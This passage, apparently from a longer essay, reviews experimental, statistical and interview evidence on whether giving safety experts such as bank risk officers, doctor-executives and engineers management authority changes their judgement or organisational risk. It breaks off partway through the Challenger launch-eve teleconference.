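It isn't clear whether holding a post for years makes an executive's bias worse. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes moral seduction theory to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. If conflicts compromise people gradually, a short experiment would capture only the beginning of the effect. On the other hand, an executive can learn from finding out whether the products she approved caught fire, whereas the agents who misjudged the company's value had no second attempt.

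The stakes were also tiny. Rahwan and colleagues cite evidence that people cheat about as much for large rewards as for small ones, which answers part of this objection. But that evidence doesn't show how carefully an engineer would check her own reasoning if a mistake could burn down somebody's house. She would also have colleagues who might sway her, such as a technician who talks her out of a bad estimate or a sales director who talks her into one. The forensic experts and auditors had no such colleagues.

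Some of the experiments also have no right answer to check the judgements against. When two groups of forensic experts score the same offender differently, at least one group must be wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which. Similarly, when a safety engineer outside management disagrees with one in management, the outsider might be the one who is wrong, because she worries too much about a fault that rarely matters.

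Participants in these experiments could not stop a launch, and had no superiors who could overrule them or exclude them from discussions. The results are therefore evidence about the expert's own judgement, and provide almost no evidence about whether a company would listen to it.

A company could run a more realistic test fairly cheaply by asking forty engineers for private estimates of the risk in a real design, randomly assigning twenty of them to the launch team for six months, and then asking all forty again. There seems to be no published experiment like this with practising engineers, doctors or risk managers.

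## Statistical studies of banks and hospitals

Nobody has assigned chief risk officers to banks at random, but banks differ widely in how much authority they give the post. Publicly traded American banks must disclose who their senior executives are and what the top five earn. Economists have used these disclosures to study whether banks with powerful risk officers suffer smaller losses, and other researchers have compared hospitals run by doctors with hospitals run by professional managers. In these studies the stakes are real and the posts can last for years, which addresses two of the main complaints about the experiments. But it is hard to infer what experts privately believed from a bank's losses or a hospital's quality score.

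### Measuring a risk officer's power

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management in the years 1994 to 2009. The 72 were the publicly listed groups among the country's 100 largest, and in 2007 they held 78% of the banking system's assets. The score has six components, four about the CRO and two about the board committee that oversees risk:

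- whether the bank has a CRO, or someone with an equivalent job covering the whole company;
- whether the CRO is an executive officer;
- whether the CRO is one of the five highest-paid executives;
- the CRO's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay;
- whether at least one independent director on the committee has experience in banking and finance;
- whether the committee met more often that year than the average for all the banks.

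These measures overlap a lot, since a CRO who earns nearly as much as the chief executive will usually be an executive officer too. Ellul and Yerramilli combined them using principal component analysis, which picks the weights so that one number captures as much of the variation between banks as possible. They therefore didn't have to decide whether high pay matters more than frequent meetings.

Most banks created the post of chief risk officer (CRO) long before they gave it much power. In 1994, 40% of the banks had a CRO, and by 2008 all did. Over the whole period, the CRO was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly records, and in 69% of the records the risk committee had no independent director with a background in finance.

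The main outcome was tail risk, the risk of very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli took the worst 5% of trading days for each bank's shares in a year, about twelve or thirteen days, and averaged the returns. On those days the typical bank's shares fell by 4.7%. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher than another's had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When they compared each bank only with itself at other times, the same difference in score was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk. An average fall of 4.7% would shrink to about 4.4% on the first estimate and 4.1% on the second.

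Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and higher share returns during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. High-scoring banks also seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more flexibly for bank size.

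Two selection effects could bias these comparisons in opposite directions. A cautious bank may choose both low risks and a strong CRO, so that the CRO gets credit for the bank's caution. Or a bank that intends to take large risks may hire a strong CRO to control them, which would make strong CROs look less effective than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of both. Banks with thinner capital, bigger derivatives businesses, and chief executives whose pay rewarded volatility tended to have higher scores. But the banks that did worst in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had lower scores than others over the next decade and showed no sign of strengthening their risk management more than the rest, which suggests a lasting culture rather than learning from experience.

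Comparing a bank with itself removes the effect of a lasting culture, but not the effect of a change in the bank's appetite for risk, such as when a new chief executive both sells the risky assets and promotes the CRO. To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A change in one bank's appetite for risk should not influence its peers, and higher predicted scores were still linked to lower tail risk. The method is reasonable, but banks of similar size had much in common besides their risk management, including their reaction to a 1999 law that let banks into new kinds of business, and any of it might have affected their later risks. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole pattern.

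It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the CRO. When Ellul and Yerramilli split the combined score into two measures, the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight, higher profits during the crisis were associated mainly with the CRO's pay, while lower tail risk and a smaller share of bad loans were associated mainly with the board's oversight. Over the longer period, CRO pay predicted lower tail risk in comparisons between banks, but neither measure did in comparisons of the same bank over time. This is decent evidence that the combination of a powerful CRO and an attentive board works, but much weaker evidence that a powerful CRO would work without an attentive board.

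### Reporting lines and pay

If an expert's independence depends on who can dismiss them, a CRO who answers to the board should be more useful than one who answers to the chief executive. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested this in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, using 372 North American banks and savings institutions, many of them far smaller than the ones Ellul and Yerramilli studied. They recorded how each bank was organised in 2006 and then looked at its share returns and return on equity from July 2007 to the end of 2008.

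Banks whose chief risk officer (CRO) reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, which in that period mostly meant losing less. Banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most other measures of risk governance, including having a separate risk committee, made no significant difference.

The banks chose their reporting lines before the crisis began, so their losses can't have caused the choice. But a nervous board might have both asked its CRO to report directly to it and kept the bank out of subprime lending. Because the study covers a single crisis, it can't compare the same bank before and after a change of reporting line. Other conventional marks of good governance mostly didn't go with better results, which is some evidence that direct reporting wasn't just a sign of a well-run bank. Banks with more independent directors did no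 better, and on some measures did worse. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had been pushing for shareholder returns before the crisis, which meant taking more risk.

The study also includes a few combined roles, though it doesn't analyse them separately. Only 49 of the 372 banks had a CRO on the executive board, and the titles that Aebi and colleagues accepted included "Chief Strategy and Risk Officer" and "Executive VP – Finance & Risk". Someone with the second title presumably had to care about the quarter's profits as well as the bank's exposure. A comparison between banks with combined roles and banks with a full-time CRO would be useful, but the study probably has too few banks with combined roles to make one.

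In *Financial regulation and securitization*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) studied whether borrowers repaid their mortgages, an outcome much closer to the decisions a risk department makes. Many subprime lenders sold their loans to investors soon after making them, so they had less reason to check whether the borrower could pay. Stronger risk management departments partly offset this temptation. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, Keys and colleagues measured strength by the risk manager's share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives, and lenders where that share was larger had lower default rates.

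Selection is a problem here too. A lender that takes credit quality seriously may pay its risk manager well and also train its loan officers properly, and the training, rather than the pay, could be preventing the defaults. Keys and colleagues had a plausible natural experiment, but it concerned how easily lenders could sell a loan, not how they paid their risk managers.

Pay is also an ambiguous measure of power, because a large pay packet could mean that a bank listens to its risk manager or that it has given the risk manager a share of the profits. In the model by Landier and colleagues, a risk manager who gains more from the riskier asset stops being an effective check, so the two should have opposite effects. Ellul and Yerramilli partly avoid the problem by leaving out the CRO's shares and options, though the remaining pay could still include a cash bonus. If the pay measures mix power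 with profit-sharing, the true benefit of power may be larger than these studies suggest.

### When banks appointed a CRO and took more risk

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a company defaults. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell works, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to make heavy use of the riskiest kinds, which are over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

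JP Morgan promoted a CRO in 2002, and by 2008 the assets underlying its credit derivatives had grown more than twentyfold. This is weak evidence, because the whole market for credit derivatives was growing very quickly in those years.

Pernell and her colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is about the CROs themselves. Risk managers gained influence in the crises of the 1980s, lost it in the boom of the 1990s, and won it back by presenting themselves as people who could raise profits. They now aimed to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", the amount earned for each unit of risk. The American Sociological Association quotes Pernell as saying that these CROs saw the bank's safety margins as a waste of shareholders' money, and derivatives as a tool for bringing risk up to the permitted limit. This resembles the bicycle engineer who comes to see on-time delivery as part of good engineering,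 except that here a whole profession seems to have changed before banks promoted its members.

The other explanation is that once a bank appointed a CRO, its other managers assumed somebody was now taking care of risk, so they worried less about it themselves. Pernell and her colleagues call this moral licensing.

### Does moral licensing explain it?

Psychologists use the term for cases in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something questionable. *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective*, a paper about consumer behaviour, describes two ways this could happen. People may treat a good deed as a credit that offsets a later act, which they still recognise as wrong. Or the good deed may serve as a credential, changing how they interpret the later act so that it no longer seems wrong.

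*Licensing via Credentials*, a report on a replication of a classic experiment, gives an example of the second process. An earlier researcher observed that restaurants with a dress code were more likely to turn away a Black couple who broke it if they had already turned away a White couple for the same reason. After refusing the White couple, the staff could be confident that refusing the Black couple was fair.

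A bank manager with a credential of this kind might reason that a bank with a CRO isn't reckless, so its latest swap must be sensible. In theory, credentials work best when an act is open to more than one interpretation, as the use of derivatives is. The same swap can protect a bank against a loss or be a bet, depending on what else the bank owns.

However, the theory was built to explain how people respond to their own good deeds, and a trader who buys more swaps didn't appoint the CRO. Pernell's account of the trader is closer to ordinary delegation, in which people pay less attention to a risk because someone else is watching it. Conscience may play little part. The difference matters because a bank could counter delegation by making each trading desk answer for its own losses, but that would do less about managers who sincerely see their bets as prudent.

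The pattern in the data also has several rival explanations. The most serious is that causation runs the other way, because a bank that plans to expand in complicated derivatives has good reason to hire someone who understands them. Ellul and Yerramilli's results support this, since banks that already had a larger derivatives business tended to have stronger risk management the following year. It would also explain why CROs were associated with swaps and credit derivatives but not with futures, which American markets have traded for centuries and which a bank would not need a new executive to manage. Outside pressure could also have produced the pattern, since investors in this period were urging banks to adopt both modern risk management and more profitable, riskier lines of business.

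Even if the appointments did cause the growth in derivatives, licensing and the CROs' own agenda predict different things. If licensing were the main cause, other managers would take more risk whatever the CRO wanted, and a visible but powerless CRO would be the most dangerous kind. If the agenda were the main cause, who the CRO was would matter a great deal, and giving an ambitious one more power would make things worse. Pernell raises the case of Canada, which offers a rough test. Many Canadian banks also appointed CROs before the crisis, but they had far less trouble with derivatives. Canadian managers should have been just as likely to relax once somebody else was looking after risk, so this counts somewhat against licensing, although Canada's banks differed from American ones in many other ways.

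Licensing would mean that managers worried less after a CRO's appointment. The study did not measure this, so licensing remains a plausible guess. The association between CROs and risky derivatives is better established than any of the explanations for it.

The association also conflicts less with Ellul and Yerramilli's results than it seems to, because a bank can hold more derivatives without suffering larger losses. In their data, banks that traded more derivatives relative to their size had lower tail risk, though the difference was too small to matter. A bank could appoint a CRO, buy a lot of swaps, and still have smaller losses than a similar bank where nobody could overrule the traders.

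### When the law required a CRO

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created something closer to a real experiment. It required every listed American bank with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and every one with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. Many large banks already had both. Others had to create them whether or not their leaders wanted to become more careful, which removes much of the selection problem.

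*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared the change in risk at banks that had to create the new posts with the change at banks that already had them. It also compared banks on either side of the legal threshold, assuming that a bank with just under $50 billion in assets is much like a bank with just over it. For the CRO requirement, this second comparison covered banks with between $20 billion and $80 billion in assets. The study measured risk by the volatility of the bank's shares and by the same measure of tail risk that Ellul and Yerramilli used.

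Neither the committee nor the CRO reduced risk. The first comparison gave weak evidence that a CRO increased it, and the second showed no effect. Risk did fall after the law came into force, but the new posts don't seem to have been the reason. The law also introduced other measures, including stress tests, and may have made banks think harder about risk in general. The word "risk" appeared 170 times in the average bank's annual report in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

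This is the best evidence on whether creating the post makes a bank safer, and it suggests that it doesn't. It is also weak evidence against moral licensing, which predicts that risk rises when a bank makes an appointment for show, as some of these banks surely did. A small rise is still possible, and banks were under much closer supervision after 2010 than when the banks in Pernell's study were buying credit derivatives.

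The result has less bearing on whether a *powerful* CRO makes a bank safer, because a bank that appoints a CRO only because the law requires it can give the new executive a small staff and no influence. Balasubramanyan and colleagues raise this possibility, and cite an earlier study by Hines and Peters that concluded that risk committees were largely symbolic even when financial institutions set them up voluntarily. The law required CROs to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not check from the filings whether they did.

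In some cases the law may have changed little more than a job title. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted someone as a CRO only if the word "risk" was in their title. Ellul and Yerramilli also counted chief credit officers and chief compliance officers with company-wide responsibilities, which is why they found a CRO at every bank in their sample by 2008. Under the title-only definition, a bank that renamed its chief credit officer "chief risk officer" in 2013 would appear to have gained a CRO, even if the same person kept doing the same work.

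### Doctors who run hospitals

A doctor who becomes a hospital's chief executive combines the roles of expert and executive about as fully as anyone could, and much more fully than a CRO does. They are responsible for the hospital's finances as well as its patients, and nobody inside it can overrule them. Amanda Goodall's theory that experts make the best leaders of other experts predicts that hospitals run by doctors will do well.

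In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall tested this on the American hospitals that a well-known media ranking placed in the top 100 for cancer, digestive disorders or heart care in 2009. She looked up each chief executive's background. Doctors ran 51 of the top 100 hospitals for cancer, 34 for digestive disorders and 37 for heart care. On the cancer list, 33 of the 51 doctor-led hospitals were in the top half. Across the three fields, doctor-led hospitals scored 8 to 9 points higher on the ranking's quality score, according to VoxEU's *Should physicians manage hospitals*. In a shorter article, Goodall (2011) puts their scores about 25% above those of the average hospital.

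These numbers are high given how few hospital chief executives are doctors. Goodall cites an estimate that doctors led only 235 of about 6,500 American hospitals, or fewer than 4%. If doctor-led hospitals had been spread evenly, each list of 100 would have contained about four.

But the best hospitals might end up with doctors in charge even if the doctors didn't make them the best. A famous cancer centre has plenty of good candidates because it employs many eminent doctors, some of whom have already run large departments. An ambitious doctor may also be willing to give up clinical work to lead it, whereas a struggling rural hospital may be glad to find anybody who can manage its finances. The data come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether these hospitals improved after a doctor took over. The sample also leaves out every hospital below the top 100, including any that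 a doctor ran badly.

A later study with a much wider sample, *Do Hospitals Led by Physician CEOs Have Better Leapfrog Scores?* by See, Shreve and colleagues (2021), found no association between a hospital's published patient safety grade and its chief executive's training. It compared 1,926 American hospitals, 139 of which had a doctor as chief executive. The doctors tended to run larger and busier hospitals, which fits the suspicion that certain kinds of hospitals are more likely to choose them.

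See and colleagues used an outcome more relevant to safety than Goodall's, since a hospital can be excellent at treating rare cancers and still be careless about infections. But their study, like Goodall's, compares different hospitals rather than following the same hospital through a change of leader. If doctors tend to take over large hospitals where safety is harder to manage, the comparison could hide a real benefit of having a doctor in charge. Still, the advantage appears among elite hospitals and disappears in a broad sample, as one would expect if a hospital's eminence led both to high scores and to the appointment of a doctor as its leader.

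Both studies compare doctors who run hospitals with professional managers in the same job, not with doctors who have no budget to meet, so neither shows how running a hospital affects a doctor's judgement.

### Why the results seem to clash

Some studies find that experts in authority make organisations safer, others that they make them riskier, and others that they have no effect. Much of this disagreement is only apparent, because the researchers studied different changes and measured different outcomes.

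| Study | What differed between organisations | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pernell and colleagues | Having a CRO | Use of risky derivatives | Higher |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Having to appoint a CRO by law | Share volatility and tail risk | No clear effect |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Strength of the CRO and the board's risk committee | Tail risk | Lower |
| Aebi and colleagues | CRO reporting to the board | Returns in the crisis | Better |
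| Keys and colleagues | Risk manager's share of executive pay | Mortgage defaults | Lower |
| Goodall | Doctor as chief executive | Ranking of clinical quality | Better |
| See and colleagues | Doctor as chief executive | Patient safety grade | No association |

The two studies of whether a bank has a CRO at all found no benefit, while the three that measured how much standing the risk function has, or whom its head answers to, did find one. The CRO's power is probably what matters, but this comparison slightly overstates the evidence for that. The study best protected against selection effects is one of the two that looked only at appointment. No law has ever forced a random-looking group of banks to give their CROs more power, so all the evidence for power comes from banks that chose to do so.

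The powerful CROs in these studies also mostly stand apart from the business. Ellul and Yerramilli define a CRO as an official whose only job is managing risk, and Aebi and colleagues found better results where the CRO bypassed the chief executive. Neither study supports giving the CRO a revenue target. If anything, Pernell's study is evidence against it, because the CROs there seem to have behaved like people in combined roles even though their title covered only risk. An expert who believes the job is to maximise returns will act on that belief, whatever their formal role.

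None of these studies recorded what the CROs advised, so they cannot show whether a CRO who reports to the chief executive sees less danger or just loses the argument more often.

Another problem is that people mostly want safety experts in authority to prevent disasters, and hardly any of the outcomes in these studies are disasters. A bank's share price on the worst dozen days of the year is a reasonable proxy for its exposure to large losses, but most banks have bad days every year and very few collapse. A hospital's quality score is even less closely related to disasters.

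Disasters are too rare for researchers to learn much about them directly from this kind of study. Suppose that 1% of hospitals have a catastrophic failure of care each year, and that putting a doctor in charge cuts the risk to 0.5%. Among 139 doctor-led hospitals, that would mean an average of about 0.7 failures a year instead of 1.4. A year with no failures would happen about half the time if doctors halved the risk, and about a quarter of the time if they made no difference, so a researcher would need many years of data to detect even this large a benefit.

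The financial crisis helped researchers because it put every bank under severe strain at once and exposed differences that had been invisible in good years. But it was a single event with its own causes, and a CRO who was good at spotting bad mortgages might be no use in the next crisis. Researchers can also exclude disasters from their data. Balasubramanyan and colleagues removed every bank that failed or that another company bought, a common way to tidy up such data. If a CRO's main achievement is to keep a bank from collapsing, a comparison of the surviving banks won't show it.

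## Interviews and surveys of experts in management

While the statistical studies relied on share prices and quality scores, other researchers have interviewed or surveyed the experts themselves. Most of these interview and survey studies are small, and their participants are not a random sample of their professions. But they record experiences that don't appear in financial accounts, such as a nurse's discovery that her old colleagues had stopped telling her the news.

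### Doctors who manage other doctors

*Hybrid manager-professionals' identity work* (McGivern, Currie and colleagues, 2015) re-examines 43 interviews with doctors who held or had held management posts in England's National Health Service. The interviews came from three studies of organisational change between 2003 and 2009. The researchers sorted the doctors by how they explained taking a management post. They called 23 of them "incidental hybrids", who saw themselves as doctors doing a stint in management, and 19 "willing hybrids", for whom managing had become part of their identity. One doctor fell in between.

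Some incidental hybrids took the post because colleagues pressed them to, including one whose colleagues chose him while he was on holiday. Others took it because they were unhappy with how managers ran the department. The largest group treated the title as something that comes with being a senior doctor, and the management work as hardly worth mentioning. Once in post, they mostly saw it as their job to represent other doctors and protect them from managers.

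The interviews give some reason to doubt that an incidental hybrid is the safer appointment, even though the new job barely affects their professional identity. A doctor who is loyal to the profession can still be a poor check on other doctors. Britain introduced annual appraisals of doctors after scandals over the murders committed by the family doctor Harold Shipman and the deaths of babies during heart surgery in Bristol. One clinical director described completing the appraisal forms to give an impression of regulation, while shielding his colleagues so that they could get on with their work. He kept an eye on them in his own way, and he may have been right that the forms measured the wrong things.

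Willing hybrids were more ready to confront their colleagues. When surgeons tried to put off discussing unwelcome data until they were in the pub, a medical director told them to challenge the figures or accept them as the basis for decisions. Willing hybrids also wanted the best service for a whole group of patients within a budget, whereas a doctor usually wants the best for the patient in the room. One public health director said that all doctors ration care and that she just admitted it. This is a different view of which risks are acceptable, but the interviews don't show whether willing hybrids also thought the risks were smaller.

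Willing hybrids tended to hold more senior posts. McGivern and colleagues think this is mostly because doctors who already identify with management go after the senior jobs, while many clinical directors climb no further because they don't want to stop being doctors. If so, much of the difference is a selection effect, and not a result of senior posts turning doctors into managers. Consistent with this, 15 of the 19 willing hybrids traced their interest in management to early in their careers, while the other four described changing their minds later. But all of them were looking back, and the researchers acknowledge that such stories may be justifications after the fact.

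*Interactive identity work of professionals in management*, a case study of clinical directors at a Dutch university hospital, gives more weight to what happens after the appointment. The doctors learned about management, found reasons to see themselves as both doctor and manager, and then worked to make the new role legitimate. Managers, nurses and people from outside the hospital helped them. An organisation may therefore have some control over how far a promoted expert changes, and could encourage more change than is good for safety.

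### Nurses who lost touch with the ward

Only one of these studies clearly followed the same people over time. In *The impact of emotionally important social identities*, Croft, Currie and Lockett (2015) studied 32 nurses in middle management at an English mental health provider. They interviewed each nurse just after a leadership course and again 12 to 18 months later, for a total of 64 interviews.

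The nurses spoke warmly about nursing but flatly about budgets and targets. Many also felt they had lost standing with other nurses. One heard from friends that people no longer told her anything. Another kept a photograph of herself in uniform on her office wall but still believed the staff saw her as an outsider.

This is a problem for the theory that experts make the best bosses of other experts, which relies partly on staff trusting someone who has done their job. These managers had done the job, but some thought that staff had begun to keep things from them. A technician at the bicycle company might hesitate to tell the new head of product development about a scorched casing, even if the two used to share a workbench. However, nurses may be an unusually hard case. *Examining hybrid nurse managers as a case of identity transition in healthcare* (Currie and Croft, 2015) cites studies suggesting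 that nurses have particular trouble in hybrid posts and are more likely to be marginalised.

To cope, some of the nurses blamed unpopular decisions on managers higher up, and one said she now cared for her staff as she had once cared for patients. Neither approach got rid of the sense of loss. At the end of the study, 27 of the 32 were still in middle management and still unhappy about it. The other five, who had moved into senior management, given up clinical work and stopped thinking of themselves as nurses, felt much better.

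If identity theory is right, the relief those five felt is not very reassuring. But they had also gone from two jobs to one, which would make most people feel less torn. Croft and colleagues leave open whether the five let go of nursing before or after they moved.

### Conflict without bias

Some of the strain comes from organisational constraints rather than divided loyalties. *Organizational constraints as root causes of role conflict* (Gilbert, Dextras-Gauthier and colleagues, 2019) reports on six focus groups with 43 people, including physician-managers, medical directors and the clinical co-managers who work with them. Participants largely agreed on what a physician-manager should do. The role conflict arose because constraints within the organisation limited what physician-managers could do from day to day, so a hospital would do little to reduce it by clarifying expectations.

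Expectations were also vague for doctors in management at an Australian teaching hospital. For *Organisational professional conflict and hybrid clinician managers* (2009), Kippist and Fitzgerald interviewed 14 people connected with a leadership course for the hospital's cancer centre. Most of the doctors had become managers reluctantly, and they had no job description for the double role. According to Kippist and Fitzgerald, doctors in such posts tend to put clinical work first, which delays management decisions and frustrates other staff. Putting patients first may not be the safe choice if the delayed decision is about a staff shortage.

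Overwork could also damage an expert's judgement. *Wearing two hats at one time* (Cassie, 2014) reports on Kerri-Ann Hughes's survey of 78 nurse managers in New Zealand, whose early results suggested that balancing operational and professional roles can contribute to burnout. An exhausted engineer can miss a fault in a battery without favouring anyone. She needs more time or another member of staff, and making her more independent won't help.

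### Risk officers as police and as partners

Between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the financial crisis, Anette Mikes surveyed risk officers at 15 large international banks and conducted more than fifty interviews. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes two jobs these officers were trying to combine. A "compliance champion" makes sure the bank meets its regulators' demands and has adequate controls, while a "business partner" helps shape the bank's decisions. Mikes argues that officers who rely too heavily on regulation may lose credibility with the business, and that those who concentrate on advice may become weaker at policing.

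Eight of the 15 chief risk officers were heavily involved in strategy. Four of them owed their influence to long experience of what can go wrong, and acted as advisers and devil's advocates. The other four had built models that adjusted each business's performance for the risk it took, which gave them a say in where their banks put money. One of the eight was pivotal in the decision to enter the Chinese market, and then helped the bank acquire a stake in a major Chinese bank. That officer would probably have struggled to review the investment impartially later.

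About two-thirds of the strategically involved officers reported directly to the chief executive, which Mikes takes as a partial sign of the support they had. Yet Aebi and colleagues found that banks with this reporting line did worse in the crisis that followed. The studies covered different banks, and neither tested whether influence reduced independence. Still, a reporting line that gives a risk officer access to senior decisions could be a handicap when the chief executive is wrong.

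### What influence costs

*From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) examines how risk officers draw the boundaries of their job. Mikes conducted 75 interviews at two large banks and 53 at five others between 2001 and 2010, and disguised the banks' names.

At "Bank B", the CRO discussed measured risks and the bank's capital, and left strategy to others. This kept the risk department separate from the people taking the risks, but it also gave the department an excuse after the bank lost heavily in the crisis. The bank's director of risk methodologies said that making or even suggesting the decisions had not been part of the job.

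The chief risk officer at "Goethebank" thought the biggest risk was a bad strategy, and raised this with the board. His colleague in charge of operational risk, which covers losses from failed processes, people or systems, worked closely with the business units so that they would tell him about their losses and near misses. Mikes concludes that risk departments built around measurement seemed better at becoming independent, but had little to contribute on strategic risks that nobody could measure. Departments like Goethebank's gained influence by leaving a blurred boundary between themselves and the business.

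Managers at "Fraser Bank" disagreed over how to calculate economic capital, an estimate of how much money a business needs to cover its losses in a very bad year. The team that calculated it believed some units were taking more risk than the existing method showed, and proposed a new one. The fastest-growing unit, which also made the largest profit, said its new allocation was unacceptably high and accused the head of the team of a vendetta. After two years of argument, he and his team left the bank.

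His successor had worked in the unit that defeated him. A new steering group gave the most powerful units a say, and in 2002 it unanimously approved a method that raised every division's capital allocation, but none radically. The risk department gained influence, including over how the bank measured and rewarded performance, though it may have wanted to allocate more capital to the fast-growing unit than it did. The interviews cannot establish how risky that unit was, so they do not show whether this was a sensible compromise or a surrender. The bank's decision changed after it replaced its expert, so it is possible that nobody at Fraser changed their mind.

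Departments with equal formal standing can also differ greatly in influence. *How experts gain influence*, by Mikes, Hall and Millo, compares the risk departments of two British banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo. The departments were equally influential in theory, but in practice Saxon's did critical work throughout the bank while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialism. The researchers attribute this to four skills, which they call trailblazing, toolmaking, teamwork and translation. Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four and Anglo's in only some.

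*How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) is a five-year study of two banks. It focuses on toolmaking, which is how risk managers adopt, use and rework their tools. It argues that tools are central to how experts compete for decision-makers' attention, alongside personal connections and formal structures.

A tool could ease the trade-off between influence and independence by bringing an expert's judgement into meetings that the expert doesn't attend. If the bicycle engineer writes a checklist that every launch team has to use, she may not need to join a launch team herself. But the teams will use it more willingly if she adapts it to their needs, including the need to launch on time.

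The nurses gained a say in budgets and staffing but lost touch with the ward, which complicates the trade-off further. A promoted engineer could similarly hear about the launch date sooner but about the casing later. If that is common, some combined roles reduce the expert's independence without improving their information about danger.

These interviews were with doctors, nurses and bankers, so applying them to safety engineers takes some guesswork, although Boeing did survey its certifying engineers about pressure from managers. An engineer who relies on line managers for access to projects seems likely to face much the same choice as a risk officer who relies on the business for information about its losses.

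### What people cannot report

*Navigating role conflict* (Wiedman, 2023) is an account by Christopher Wiedman, a physical therapist who ran the therapy department of a rural American hospital. After seven years the department had tripled in size and ranked near the top for patient satisfaction, and he went into his annual review confident. The chief executive then brought up two years of poor staff surveys. Wiedman's team found him hurried and unapproachable, and said he interrupted and didn't listen. He was seeing 20 or more patients a day and fitting his management work in between.

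If a researcher had interviewed him the week before, he would probably have told a success story and believed it. His problem was with leadership, not safety, but a shift in safety judgement could be even harder to notice because there may be no annoyed staff to point it out. The forensic experts in the experiments did not think they were biased either. If the bicycle engineer's estimate of the fire risk had slipped, she could honestly tell an interviewer that she was as careful as ever.

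People also shape their answers to suit the listener. The main researcher in the nurse study had been a nurse herself, which probably helped the managers speak freely but may also have encouraged them to sound like nurses. A risk officer talking to a business school professor after a crisis has an obvious reason to say that somebody else made the disastrous decision.

Interviews are better evidence of what a post feels like and whom an expert talks to than of whether the expert's judgement has changed. To test for a change in judgement, researchers would need to compare decisions. If the bicycle company kept the engineer's old test reports, someone could give her a few of the same designs again, with the names removed, and see whether she now passes any she used to fail.

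## Accident inquiries: Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX

Accident inquiries can question an expert under oath about a single decision and compare the answers with the accounts of others who were there. The best-documented case of an engineering executive reversing a safety recommendation came the night before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) includes long testimony about that night, when the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching and then reversed its advice.

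### The joints and the cold

Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, one behind the other. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the first ring across its groove and into a gap before the metal joint flexed open. If the ring moved too slowly, hot gas would get past it and the second ring would have to seal the joint. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected boosters after flights, estimated that the second ring would probably work for the first 170 milliseconds, was less likely to work between 170 and 330, and might well fail after that.

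Cold made the rubber stiff and the grease around it thick. Boisjoly compared the effect to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In bench tests, engineers squeezed a piece of O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F (38°C) the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

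The coldest launch before Challenger's was in January 1985, with the O-rings at about 53°F (12°C) by Thiokol's calculation. Gas got past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. That July, after a different joint had failed more seriously, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that the same failure in one of the joints between segments could kill a crew. Lund set up a team to work on the seals. In August another engineer, Arnie Thompson, recommended stopping flights until the joints squeezed the rings about twice as hard, but the flights continued.

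### The evening of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Allan McDonald, who directed the company's shuttle booster project and was in Florida for the launch, asked them to involve Lund so that this would be an engineering decision rather than a programme management one. Later forecasts were slightly warmer, and Thiokol calculated that the O-rings would be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch.

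At about 8.45 p.m. Florida time, a teleconference began between Thiokol in Utah, NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama, which managed the boosters, and the launch site. The engineers presented their charts, some handwritten because there had been no time to type them. Lund then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, and nobody from Thiokol argued for launching.

Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, said the data didn't support the conclusion, since gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy also asked at one point whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He told the Rogers Commission that he was objecting to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, and that he thought only the people in the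 room with him had heard the remark. But Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer in Utah, recalled a comment about April as one of those that made him feel pressured.

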